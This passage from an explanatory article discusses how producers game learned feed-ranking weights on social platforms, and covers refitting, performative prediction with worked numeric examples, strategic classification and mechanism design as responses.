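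Publishing the rules makes manipulation easier. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan raised the risk that producers would use published weights to game the system. X withholds some details, such as how fast a reply has to be to count as spam. Secrecy doesn't fully prevent manipulation, though, since the Polish parties that shifted to negative posts on Facebook could learn what worked by watching how their posts did.

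### Refitting after producers adapt

The case for automation is that a model can respond to manipulation without anyone recognising the tactic. The anchor method shows how, under the earlier assumption that users press "See less often" on 10% of the items they don't value and on none of the others. If users press it on 5 of 1,000 retweeted items, about 50 of those items were unvalued, so a retweeted item has a 0.95 probability of being valued. If producers then bait retweets and add 500 retweeted items, 300 of them unvalued, users will press it about 30 more times. Refitting the model lowers the probability to 0.77. A platform could refit every few days, whereas Facebook took about three years to stop counting anger as approval.

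However, refitting lowers the inferred value of every retweet, including retweets of honest posts, unless the model can distinguish the baited ones. Producers could also manipulate the anchor. A group of accounts that pressed "See less often" on a rival's posts would lower the inferred value of those posts and of the behaviours that usually accompany them. A group can similarly attack a system with hand-set weights by falsely reporting a rival's posts, but this doesn't change the weight of a like or a retweet.

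Other learned objectives are more vulnerable to manipulation. Interaction-grounded learning infers that a user is satisfied when their behaviour reveals which item they saw. A post that asks people to reply with their birth month would draw replies from people who don't care about it, and the method would count these replies as satisfaction because they clearly identify the post. A network trained to treat comments as approval has the same weakness, and retraining makes it worse.

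Even if each refit finds the best weight for producers' current behavior, the weight may never settle, because producers adapt to each new one. Milli and colleagues caution that regular retraining is not always the best response, citing performative prediction, a field of machine learning that studies predictions that change what they predict. As an invented example, suppose a platform refits the weight on replies each month, after producers have adapted to the previous weight. If the best new weight is 6 minus half the old one, the weight goes from 5 to 3.5, then 4.25, then 3.88, and eventually settles at 4. If producers react more strongly, so that the best new weight is 8.8 minus 1.2 times the old one, the weight goes from 5 to 2.8, then 5.4, then 2.3, and the swings keep growing.

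A weight that stops changing when refitted isn't necessarily the best one either. The weight of 4 is right for the posts it encourages. A weight of 3 would look too low for those posts, but it would also encourage less bait, and users might be happier with the result. Refitting can't show this because it is always based on the current posts.

### Choosing weights before producers respond

Research on strategic classification instead looks for decision rules that still work after people change their behaviour to satisfy them. An algorithm can do this for feeds in the two-producer model, searching for the weights that give producers the least reason to manipulate once the costs of manipulation are known. Milli and colleagues also cite a result that noisier signals sometimes lead to better outcomes when manipulation costs some people less than others, because partly random outcomes are harder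 to manipulate.

The algorithm lacks the costs. Logs don't record tactics that nobody has tried, and Milli and colleagues consider strategy-robustness the hardest of the three properties to measure. They suggest asking producers and relying on knowledge of the trade. People can do this well, as the Facebook employee with the coffee example did. YouTube's staff reasoned similarly when the site switched from views to watch time, warning creators that familiar tactics such as making videos shorter might backfire.

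The usual experiments don't show how producers will adapt to new weights, whether those weights are inferred or set by hand. An A/B test that gives some users new weights for two weeks measures how those users respond to posts that already exist. Producers see only their total audience across both groups, so they have little reason to adapt to weights that apply to a small share of users. ShareChat's three weeks of randomised weights had this limitation, as does any test an employee runs before editing a weight by hand. Testing producers directly is harder. If a platform applied new weights to half of them, the two halves would compete for the same places in people's feeds, so one half would gain partly by taking views from the other.

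Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, of Google Research, argue that recommenders should model the incentives of producers, advertisers and users together. They propose using mechanism design, the branch of economics that devises rules under which self-interested people produce good outcomes. Unlike the value-inference models described earlier, a recommender built this way would account for how producers might respond before it changed the ranking. A language model such as Grok can also recognise a plea for replies from the wording of a post, before the logs contain evidence that anyone regretted answering it, which weakens the argument that only people can spot a new trick.
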